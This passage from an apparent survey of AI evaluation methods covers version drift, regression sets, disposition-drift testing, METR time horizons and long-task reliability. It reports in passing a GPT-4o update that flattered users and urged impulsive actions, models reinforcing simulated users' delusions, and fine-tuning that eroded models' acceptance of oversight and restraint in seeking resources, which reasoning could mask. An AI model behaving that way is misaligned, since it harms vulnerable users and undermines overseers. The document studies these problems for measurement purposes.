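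Much of the remaining drop came from the June version ignoring an instruction to reason step by step. Its average reply was 4 characters long, compared with 638 in March. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. A different prompt might have fixed the drop, but AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that a developer whose software relied on the original prompt would still have seen a large one.

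A change in format can also hide an improvement. On programming problems, the share of GPT-4's unedited replies that passed the tests fell from 52% to 10% because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%.

A drift test needs a balanced mix of correct answers, so that a new default answer doesn't look like a loss of ability. It also needs a same-version baseline, which shows how much the results differ when nothing has changed. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 an opinion survey, 27% of its answers changed between the March and June versions, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version.

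### Regression sets

A regression set is a fixed collection of inputs that an evaluator runs on every version of a system. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose summarising the comparison by the share of requests whose outcome changed:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[g_{\text{old}}(x_i)\neq g_{\text{new}}(x_i)]$$

Here $g(x)$ is the outcome a version produces for request $x$, such as approving a refund, denying it or passing the request to a person.

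Suppose an airline runs 100 refund requests on two versions of its agent, which can only approve or deny them.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 70 | 10 |
| Old version wrong | 10 | 10 |

Both versions are 80% accurate, yet a fifth of the decisions changed, so $D$ is 20%. McNemar's test would also show no difference, because the ten gains cancel the ten losses. But the agent now gets ten requests wrong that it used to handle correctly, and the airline's staff may no longer be checking requests of that kind.

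Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern on questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points, and 12.2% of its answers changed.

Abbas and colleagues point out that a changed outcome may be an improvement, and that $D$ doesn't detect changes in a reply's content if the type of outcome stays the same. For example, both versions might approve a refund, but the new one might promise the wrong amount. The evaluator therefore has to score the answers as well.

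$D$ also includes run-to-run noise. If the old version approves a request with probability $p$ and the new one with probability $q$, single runs of the two versions will give different decisions with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. If nothing has changed, $q = p$ and this is $2p(1-p)$. Two runs of an agent that makes the right decision on each request 90% of the time will therefore differ on 18% of requests, so a $D$ of 20% could be almost entirely noise.

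To correct for this, the evaluator can run each version twice and subtract the average disagreement of a version with itself:

$$D_{\text{old,new}}-\frac{D_{\text{old,old}}+D_{\text{new,new}}}{2} = \text{average of }(p-q)^2$$

With two possible outcomes, this is half the MMD from the previous section if two replies count as similar only when they lead to the same outcome. The correction reduces the 27% for GPT-3.5's survey answers to about 22%, so most of the change came from the new version.

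The evaluator has to collect repeated runs of the old version while it is still available. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models attempt harmful persuasion. During that work, Google changed the available version of Gemini 2.5 Pro twice and began retiring the earlier ones. On topics such as physical violence, the last version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones.

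### When noise gets called drift

The January 2026 paper *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* measured how much replies vary when nothing has changed. The researchers sent each prompt 20 or 30 times and divided the number of distinct replies by the number of runs. At temperature zero, the result was 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, it was 0.99 for both.

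The paper counts this as a form of drift. However, at temperature 0.7, a monitoring system that compared the exact text of today's replies with yesterday's would report a change for almost every prompt, even if the provider had changed nothing. The measure also depends on the number of runs, so a perfectly consistent model scores 0.05 with 20 runs and 0.03 with 30. It also counts harmless rewording as a difference, which can be avoided by comparing outcomes, such as whether the agent approved the refund.

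Noise can also make the result of a pass/fail test look like evidence of a silent update. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that companies write "production contracts" for the models they use. A contract sets a minimum standard for each kind of task, and the company adopts a new version of the model only if it meets every standard. For instance, a contract might require 95% of database code to pass its tests and every structured output to have a valid format.

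They tried this by hand on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, with 25 prompts and three to five runs of each. Database and login code stayed fairly stable across models, but output in JSON, a structured data format, varied more. Opus 4.5 wrapped some of its output in extra fields, for example, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Any of these failures might break the software that reads the output, and an average score could have hidden them.

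One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. Chishti and colleagues thought this suggested a silent change in infrastructure, but they also found that identical prompts could pass in one run and fail in another. If a prompt passes 80% of the time, there is a one-in-four chance that it will pass all three runs one day and fail at least one of three the next.

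Contracts that require 100% compliance have the same problem, because they would often block a version that is no worse than the current one. A model that produces valid output 99% of the time will fail at least one of 100 checks in 63% of tests. Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition and list calibration as an open problem.

### Drift in a model's dispositions

Some changes in a model's behaviour matter even if they don't affect its accuracy, such as becoming more willing to help with dangerous requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a test with a stated precision for detecting changes in a model's disposition, meaning its stable tendencies.

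The test covers three tendencies: declining resources or influence that a task doesn't need, accepting human oversight, and refusing harmful requests. The first two have 30 questions each, with six paraphrases of every question, and the third has 35 questions without paraphrases. A separate model classifies each reply as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the percentage of aligned replies. The error bars treat each question, not each paraphrase, as independent.

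A null test checks whether the measurement shows a change when there is none. Kaplan ran each of 40 models or configurations twice on the questions about resources and influence. The two results typically differed by about three percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance at the 5% level.

The smallest detectable change is the drift the test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level, or 2.8 standard errors. On the same questions, it was about 3 points for the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, and about 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama 3.1 8B. On harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving these values would take four times as many questions. A better classifier would help little, since most of the noise came from the models being tested.

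To create drift of known strength, Kaplan trained both models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that were subtly harmful. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned replies about resources and influence, compared with training on correct answers only.

| Harmful share | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
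| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At 75%, a model whose behaviour had changed by 30 points with reasoning off would still pass a test with reasoning on. In a separate experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning hid roughly four fifths of the drift at this level. An evaluator who tests only the default setting could therefore miss a change that appears when an operator switches reasoning off to save money. An average can also hide drift. In a preliminary run, the average score over seven tendencies didn't change detectably, although the score for turning down resources and influence fell by about 18 points.

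Kaplan tested only two small models and didn't test any updates by providers. Results for the same unmodified model also differed by up to about three points between servers, which is as large as the smallest change the test can detect. People who monitor a commercial API usually can't choose the server, so they would need a wider margin when testing for changes.

The behaviour of commercial services can change greatly. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a simulated user, for example, showed signs of mania or explored conspiracy theories. They counted harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help, and weighted each instance by its strength. In August 2025, the model that OpenAI's API served as gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times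 as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, helpful behaviour was far more common.

The August results came from an earlier benchmark, SpiralBench, so differences in procedure could have contributed to the reversal. But GPT-4o's results stayed about the same between the two tests, which makes it less likely that those differences explain all of it. The comparison used only 14 conversations per model, each with 20 turns, and a judge model graded them. People who graded the October conversations found about 2.6 times as much helpful as harmful behaviour, while the judge found roughly ten times as much.

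OpenAI documents gpt-5-chat-latest as a name for whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT currently uses, so the model behind that name is likely to change. Results also depend on the interface. In the October tests, GPT-4o showed 1.7 times as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, so an API test may not measure what ChatGPT users experience.

### What providers' own tests missed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began reversing the update on 28 April.

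OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before the release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI had told its testers to focus on tone and style but had not explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but users in a trial that compared the two versions rated the new one well, so the company released it. User ratings are a poor check for flattery because people may like being flattered. After users complained, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to expand its evaluations and let more people test updates before release. The update was one of several made under the same name. Willison (2025) noted that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch.

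Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025 came from the software that runs the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August with 0.8% of requests, and a routine change in how the company balanced traffic raised the share to its peak of 16% on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and their later messages were likely to go to the same wrong servers.
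- A faulty setting occasionally gave high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so some English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code had obvious syntax errors.
- A compiler bug sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. A temporary fix from December 2024 had hidden this bug until engineers removed the fix in August.

Users began reporting worse replies in early August, but Anthropic at first couldn't tell their reports from the usual complaints. Its benchmarks didn't show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An average score also changes little when a fault affects few replies. Even if the routing error had made every affected reply wrong, it would initially have lowered a benchmark score by at most 0.8 points, less than the typical run-to-run variation on SWE-bench Verified.

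The growing number of reports led Anthropic to investigate in late August. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the bugs had different symptoms on different hardware. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because it could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. Specific examples from users helped engineers isolate the causes. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations. It also planned to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, where a routing error would show up.

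### When the requests change

To detect input drift, operators compare recent requests with earlier ones, usually with one of two statistics.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares a numerical feature, such as the length of a request. If $F_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $F_{\text{new}}(x)$ are the shares of requests no longer than $x$ in each period, it is the largest gap between them:

$$KS = \max_x |F_{\text{old}}(x)-F_{\text{new}}(x)|$$

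If 60% of requests used to have at most 50 words and now 45% do, $KS$ is at least 0.15. With 1,000 requests in each period, a $KS$ of about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level. With 100,000, a $KS$ of about 0.006 is significant, so a busy service will get alarms about differences too small to matter.

The population stability index (PSI) compares the shares of requests in different categories. If category $i$ had share $p_i$ before and has share $q_i$ now,

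$$PSI = \sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

By convention, a value below 0.1 counts as a small shift and one above 0.25 as a large one.

Both statistics can also compare outputs. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) uses them to check whether the brands that models recommend change over time. Such a check can easily measure the wrong thing. According to a correction to the paper, one drift test in the first version counted the word "Research" in each answer instead of the brands.

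Neither statistic can show that answers became worse, because neither measures whether they were right. Suppose an airline's agent stays the same, but a week of storms changes the requests it receives as follows.

| Type of request | Share before | Share now | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple refund | 70% | 50% | 95% |
| Storm cancellation | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Other | 20% | 20% | 85% |

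The PSI is 0.29, a large shift, and the agent's overall success rate falls from 89.5% to 82.5%. If the agent handled storm cancellations as well as simple refunds, the PSI would be the same but the success rate wouldn't fall. If an update made the agent worse at every type of request while the share of each type stayed fixed, the PSI would be zero.

To separate the two causes, the airline has to grade a sample of recent requests of each type. With $s_i$ and $s_i'$ as the old and new success rates for type $i$,

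$$\text{change in success} = \sum_i (q_i-p_i)\,s_i + \sum_i q_i\,(s_i'-s_i)$$

The first sum is the effect of different requests, and the second is the effect of the agent doing better or worse on the same type of request. In the storm example, the first sum is −7 points and the second is zero. This works only if the types are narrow enough, since storm cancellations may themselves become harder when more of them involve connecting flights. A fixed regression set avoids that problem because its requests never change, but it may gradually stop resembling what customers ask for. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend testing each update on both a fixed set and a fresh one.

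## How success falls as tasks get longer

The simplest model of long tasks is the one used in the first section, where an agent got 99% of its steps right. Each of $n$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$, and one failed step ruins the task:

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

Solving for $n$ gives the longest task that the agent completes with probability $s$:

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

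| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to its score on a single-step test, but it lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues argued in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that short benchmarks can therefore make progress look slower than it is. The table also shows how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to finish them reliably. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right has a 50% chance of finishing a 693-step task, but it has a 99% chance only on tasks of up to ten steps.

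### Why the steps are not independent

Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan for a long task and the knowledge it required, so they only had to carry out the plan. Accuracy per step still fell as the number of steps grew, partly because models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in the context. Larger models had the same problem, though reasoning before each answer reduced it.

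Mistakes that make further mistakes more likely lower the success rate only when the agent can recover from some of them, because if a single mistake ruins the task, later ones don't matter. A coding agent that runs its tests and fixes what fails can do much better than $p^n$, but its advantage shrinks if each error makes the next one more likely.

A longer task can also make its early steps harder. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B chains of simple calculations in which each step used the previous result. Each 24-step chain was identical to the first half of a 48-step chain. In 800 runs at each length (100 chains, eight runs each), the model got the first 24 steps right 697 times when the task ended there, but only 573 times when it continued to step 48. In a repeat with the model's recommended settings, the failure rate on steps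 19 to 24, among runs that were correct up to that point, was 1.8% in the short version and 13.4% in the long one.

The drop was even larger for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the task had 96 steps. Most of Qwen's drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. The lists accounted for about half of gpt-oss-20b's drop.

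Accuracy can fall as tasks get longer even when the steps don't depend on one another. When Qwen received 48 separate calculations instead of 24, its accuracy on the first 24 fell by 3.6 percentage points from 99.9%. Zhao cites a similar finding by Li and colleagues, who think that models reason less about each part when they get many at once.

When Zhao supplied the correct result of step 24 and asked for the rest as a new task, Qwen's failure rates returned to about the level of the short version. An engineer can split a long job in the same way if she can check the intermediate result. The experiments used two small models and an artificial task without tools, so they don't show how large the effect is for agents doing ordinary work.

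### METR's time horizon

Most real tasks have no natural number of steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long a person takes to do it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Collect self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
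2. Pay skilled professionals to attempt them, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If there is no reliable time for a task, estimate one.
3. Run the agent on each task six times, and check the runs for cheating.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. Find the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is logistic. For a task that takes a person time $t$,

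$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls. Setting $P$ to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of $h/4^{1/\beta}$. An agent with an $h$ of two hours and a $\beta$ of 1 therefore has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and an experienced employee would often be faster. Repeating a task does not make it longer. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work.

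A 50% success rate at a given task length can combine tasks that a model always solves with tasks it never solves. METR originally measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. An engineer who knows only the horizon can't tell which of these groups her task belongs to.

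### The suite runs out of hard tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The number that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The table shows some of the revised 50% horizons and two later estimates.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Date of estimate |
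|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | January 2026 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | March 2026 |
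| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | May 2026 |

The intervals widen because the suite has few tasks that the newest models fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that she did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, partly because many of the human completion times for long tasks were guesses. Joel Becker of METR told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task might change a measured horizon of 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). At the time of the Mythos estimate, only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are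 unreliable with this suite.

Longer tasks are expensive to add. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. It would also be hard to find people to do it, because few experienced programmers can take a month off from their jobs.

METR added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update also includes open-ended work that is hard to score automatically. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A long time horizon on tasks that a program can check is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do on tasks that require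 this kind of judgment.

### How much the horizon depends on the method

Because of how the curve is fitted, a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. When Alexander Barry of METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded in every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten it. A flatter curve drops to 80% at a shorter task length and to 50% at a longer one, so removing the failures also nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

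Barry also found that leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to about seven hours, mainly because of its high scores on a few research tasks. He estimated that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for errors in the human times might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by 30%, but he couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

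The growth rate of horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included uncertainty in the human times and varied the analysis in several ways. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The choice of tasks can still affect the trend. METR's January revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, partly by lowering the horizons of older models.

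The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people can add much more difficulty for AI at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty for 26 models without assuming a straight line. Difficulty barely increased between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

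### A half-life for agents

METR's logistic curve describes the data without explaining why success falls. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation based on the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of a task given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is constant, success falls exponentially:

$$P(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/h}$$

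Here $\lambda$ is the hazard rate and the 50% horizon $h$ is the agent's half-life. This is the $p^n$ model with task length measured in minutes of human work instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

The model also predicts the horizon at any success rate. The 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. An agent with a half-life of two hours would have an 80% horizon of 39 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than two minutes. If horizons double every seven months, as METR originally estimated, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

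METR measured horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.32 given the noise. He judged that exponential curves fitted about as well as METR's overall, with one parameter instead of two, but he left a formal statistical comparison to others. The people in METR's study did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was more than 20%.

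### Curves with a falling hazard

In January 2026, Fergus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which survival researchers often use:

$$P(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

The scale $s$ sets how long tasks can get before success falls far, and the shape $\kappa$ sets how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant when $\kappa$ is 1, falls when $\kappa$ is below 1 and rises when $\kappa$ is above 1. According to Zhao, Hamilton found a shape of about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models. Ord revised his view in February and concluded that agents' hazard rates probably decline during a task.

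For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard implies more failures on short tasks than a constant hazard does. The following horizons are for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 2.8 hours | 5 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 1.0 hours | 17 seconds |

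The last row uses roughly the slope that METR's method gives for Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, or a tenth of its 50% horizon. Some of the difference between this ratio and Ord's 0.32 may be an artefact, because errors in the human times also lower the 80% horizon. The Weibull and logistic curves were about equally good at predicting groups of tasks that Barry had left out of the fit, so the data provide little reason to prefer one 99% horizon to another.

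### Falling hazards or a mixture of tasks?

The curve compares different tasks, and some tasks of the same length are harder for an agent than others. Zhao shows that this variation in difficulty alone can make a constant hazard look like a falling one, as Ord had pointed out in a 2025 footnote.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent has a half-life of eight hours on the easy tasks and one hour on the hard ones, and its hazard stays constant during each task.

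| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% |

Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy group, where the hazard was low from the start. On average, the agent has a 29% chance of failing in the first hour but only a 9% chance of failing in the ninth, if it gets that far. An evaluator who sees only these averages would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes safer as it works.

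The same averages could also come from tasks of equal difficulty with a truly falling hazard, or from tasks of very unequal difficulty with a rising one. Zhao proves that any logistic horizon curve with a slope below 1 is compatible with all of these explanations. A slope of exactly 1 rules out only a falling hazard, within his family of models. The slope is at most 1 whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Testing more tasks would make the curve more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

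### What repeated runs and checkpoints add

Running each task twice can distinguish some of these explanations. In the two-group example, the agent succeeds in both runs of a four-hour task with probability 0.71² if the task is easy and 0.06² if it is hard, for an average of 25%. If all four-hour tasks were equally difficult, the agent would succeed in both runs with probability 0.385², or 15%.

The 25% is also the success rate for a single run of an eight-hour task. This is no coincidence, because with a constant hazard, two four-hour runs expose the agent to the same total risk as one eight-hour run. More generally, if the hazard within each task follows a Weibull curve with shape $k$, then

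$$P_{\text{both}}(t) = P(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

where $P_{\text{both}}$ is the chance that two runs both succeed (pass^2). If two runs at four hours match one run at less than eight hours, $k$ is above 1 and the hazard rises. If they match one run at more than eight hours, the hazard falls.

Zhao applied this test to METR's data. In the main analyses, no 95% interval indicated a falling hazard, but some indicated a rising one. When he compared only runs that METR had started at different times, the intervals indicated a rising hazard for all five frontier models in the first data release and three of five in the second. But when he used only tasks with measured human times in the second release, none of the ten frontier models showed a clearly rising hazard.

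These results depend on three assumptions: runs of the same task are independent, the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao's experiment with the calculations shows that the last assumption can fail. If longer tasks are harder from the first step, success across tasks falls more steeply, and the test can indicate a rising hazard even if the hazard within each run is constant.

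Methods that record only whether a run finally succeeded cannot detect this problem in general. Evaluators need to build tasks of different lengths that begin in the same way, and record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. They can then compare the shared beginnings, ideally by running the same task at two lengths, as Zhao did. Benchmarks that already include repeated runs would need only modest changes.

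### Markov chains

Researchers can also use step-by-step records to model how a run moves towards success or failure. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) sorts the steps of agents' trajectories into states such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, then counts how often each state leads to another state, to success or to failure. These counts give an absorbing Markov chain, called "absorbing" because a run that reaches success or failure stays there.

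Suppose an agent can be working normally or recovering from an error, and that while working normally it has the following chances at each step.

| Current state | Working next | Recovering next | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 68% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Recovering | 60% | 25% | 0% | 15% |

Let $w$ be the chance of eventual success from the working state and $r$ the chance from the recovering state. Then

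$$w = 0.10+0.68w+0.20r, \qquad r = 0.60w+0.25r$$

The solution is $w$ = 62.5% and $r$ = 50%. If a fallback tool raised the chance of returning to work from 60% to 70% and cut the chance of failing during recovery from 15% to 5%, $w$ would rise to 75%. An engineer can use this calculation to estimate whether a change is worth testing before running another full benchmark.

For any number of states, let $Q$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving between unfinished states, $u$ the column of probabilities of succeeding from each of them and $e$ a row that marks the starting state. The chance of success within $d$ steps is

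$$R(d) = e\,(I-Q^d)(I-Q)^{-1}u$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. As $d$ grows, this approaches the chance of eventual success.

The calculation assumes that the next step depends only on the current state, that the probabilities stay the same throughout the run, and that every run eventually ends. An agent that is more likely to make a mistake after an earlier one violates the first assumption unless the states record those mistakes. Predicting pass@k or pass^k from the chain also requires assuming that repeated runs are independent and that all tasks are equally hard, which is seldom true, as the measured pass^k of coding agents showed.

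Tran-Truong and Le provide two checks. One uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the predicted number of steps to success with the observed number. The other tests whether adding the previous state improves the predictions enough to justify the extra parameters. Both are needed, because when the researchers generated 15 datasets in which the previous state mattered, the first check detected this in none of them and the second detected it in all 15.

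They also fitted chains to 200 simulated trajectories for each of seven agent designs and predicted the results of 200 others. The predicted success curves were within 5.3 percentage points of the observed ones. However, Markov chains generated the trajectories, so this tests the fitting procedure and not whether real agents behave like Markov chains. The method still has to be tested on raw trajectories from benchmarks such as SWE-bench and τ-bench.

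### Why nobody reports a 99% horizon

Many uses need much more than 50% or even 80% reliability. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's original time-horizon study, notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates above 98%, especially when errors are serious and hard to spot. But he estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths.

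Completing 300 independent tasks without a failure is just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time. This agrees with the earlier formula for answers that all match. Showing the same for each doubling of task length from one minute to 17 hours would take ten groups of 300 tasks, or 3,000 in total, compared with 228 in METR's January suite. Repeating the same few tasks would not help, because they might not include the kind that the agent fails.

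The shortage of data also affects the 80% horizon. METR's curve has only two parameters, so results on tasks of every length influence both the 50% and 80% horizons. Kwa points out that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent got better at very long tasks, which flattens the fitted curve.

Broken tasks, such as those with a wrong answer key, distort the measured horizon far more when the required success rate is high. Suppose 2% of the tasks at every length are impossible to pass. If an agent has a constant hazard on the remaining tasks, its measured 50% horizon falls by 3% and its 80% horizon by 9%. Its 99% horizon drops to zero, because even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

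## Partial progress, breakdown and the step where a long run fails

On a pass/fail test, an agent that completes 90% of a long task scores the same as one that fails at the first step. Time horizons use pass/fail results, so they don't distinguish the two either. To improve the agent, an engineer needs to know how far each run got and where it went wrong.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, propose four metrics for long tasks:

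- The reliability decay curve shows how pass^k changes with task length.
- The graceful degradation score gives partial credit for the parts of a task that the agent completes.
- The variance amplification factor compares how much results vary on long tasks and on short ones.
- The meltdown onset point is the step at which an agent's tool calls become disorganised.

They tested the metrics on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided evenly among four length categories that ranged from under five minutes to over two hours of human work. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds at a temperature of 0.7, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

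### Success by task length

In the basic scaffold, where the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result in a loop, average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 96.0% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
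| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Average of all ten | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

Most of the drop came between the first two groups. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B did about equally well on the shortest tasks but were 20 points apart on the longest, so a benchmark of short tasks would have been a poor basis for choosing between them.

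Khanal and colleagues define the curve with pass^k but plot pass@1, so the plotted curve doesn't show how consistent the agents were. The paper also incorrectly lists DeepSeek V3's summary slope as −0.001 per group, when the model's success rates give −0.047.

The effect of length depended heavily on the kind of task. Partial credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. In a pilot, document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25.

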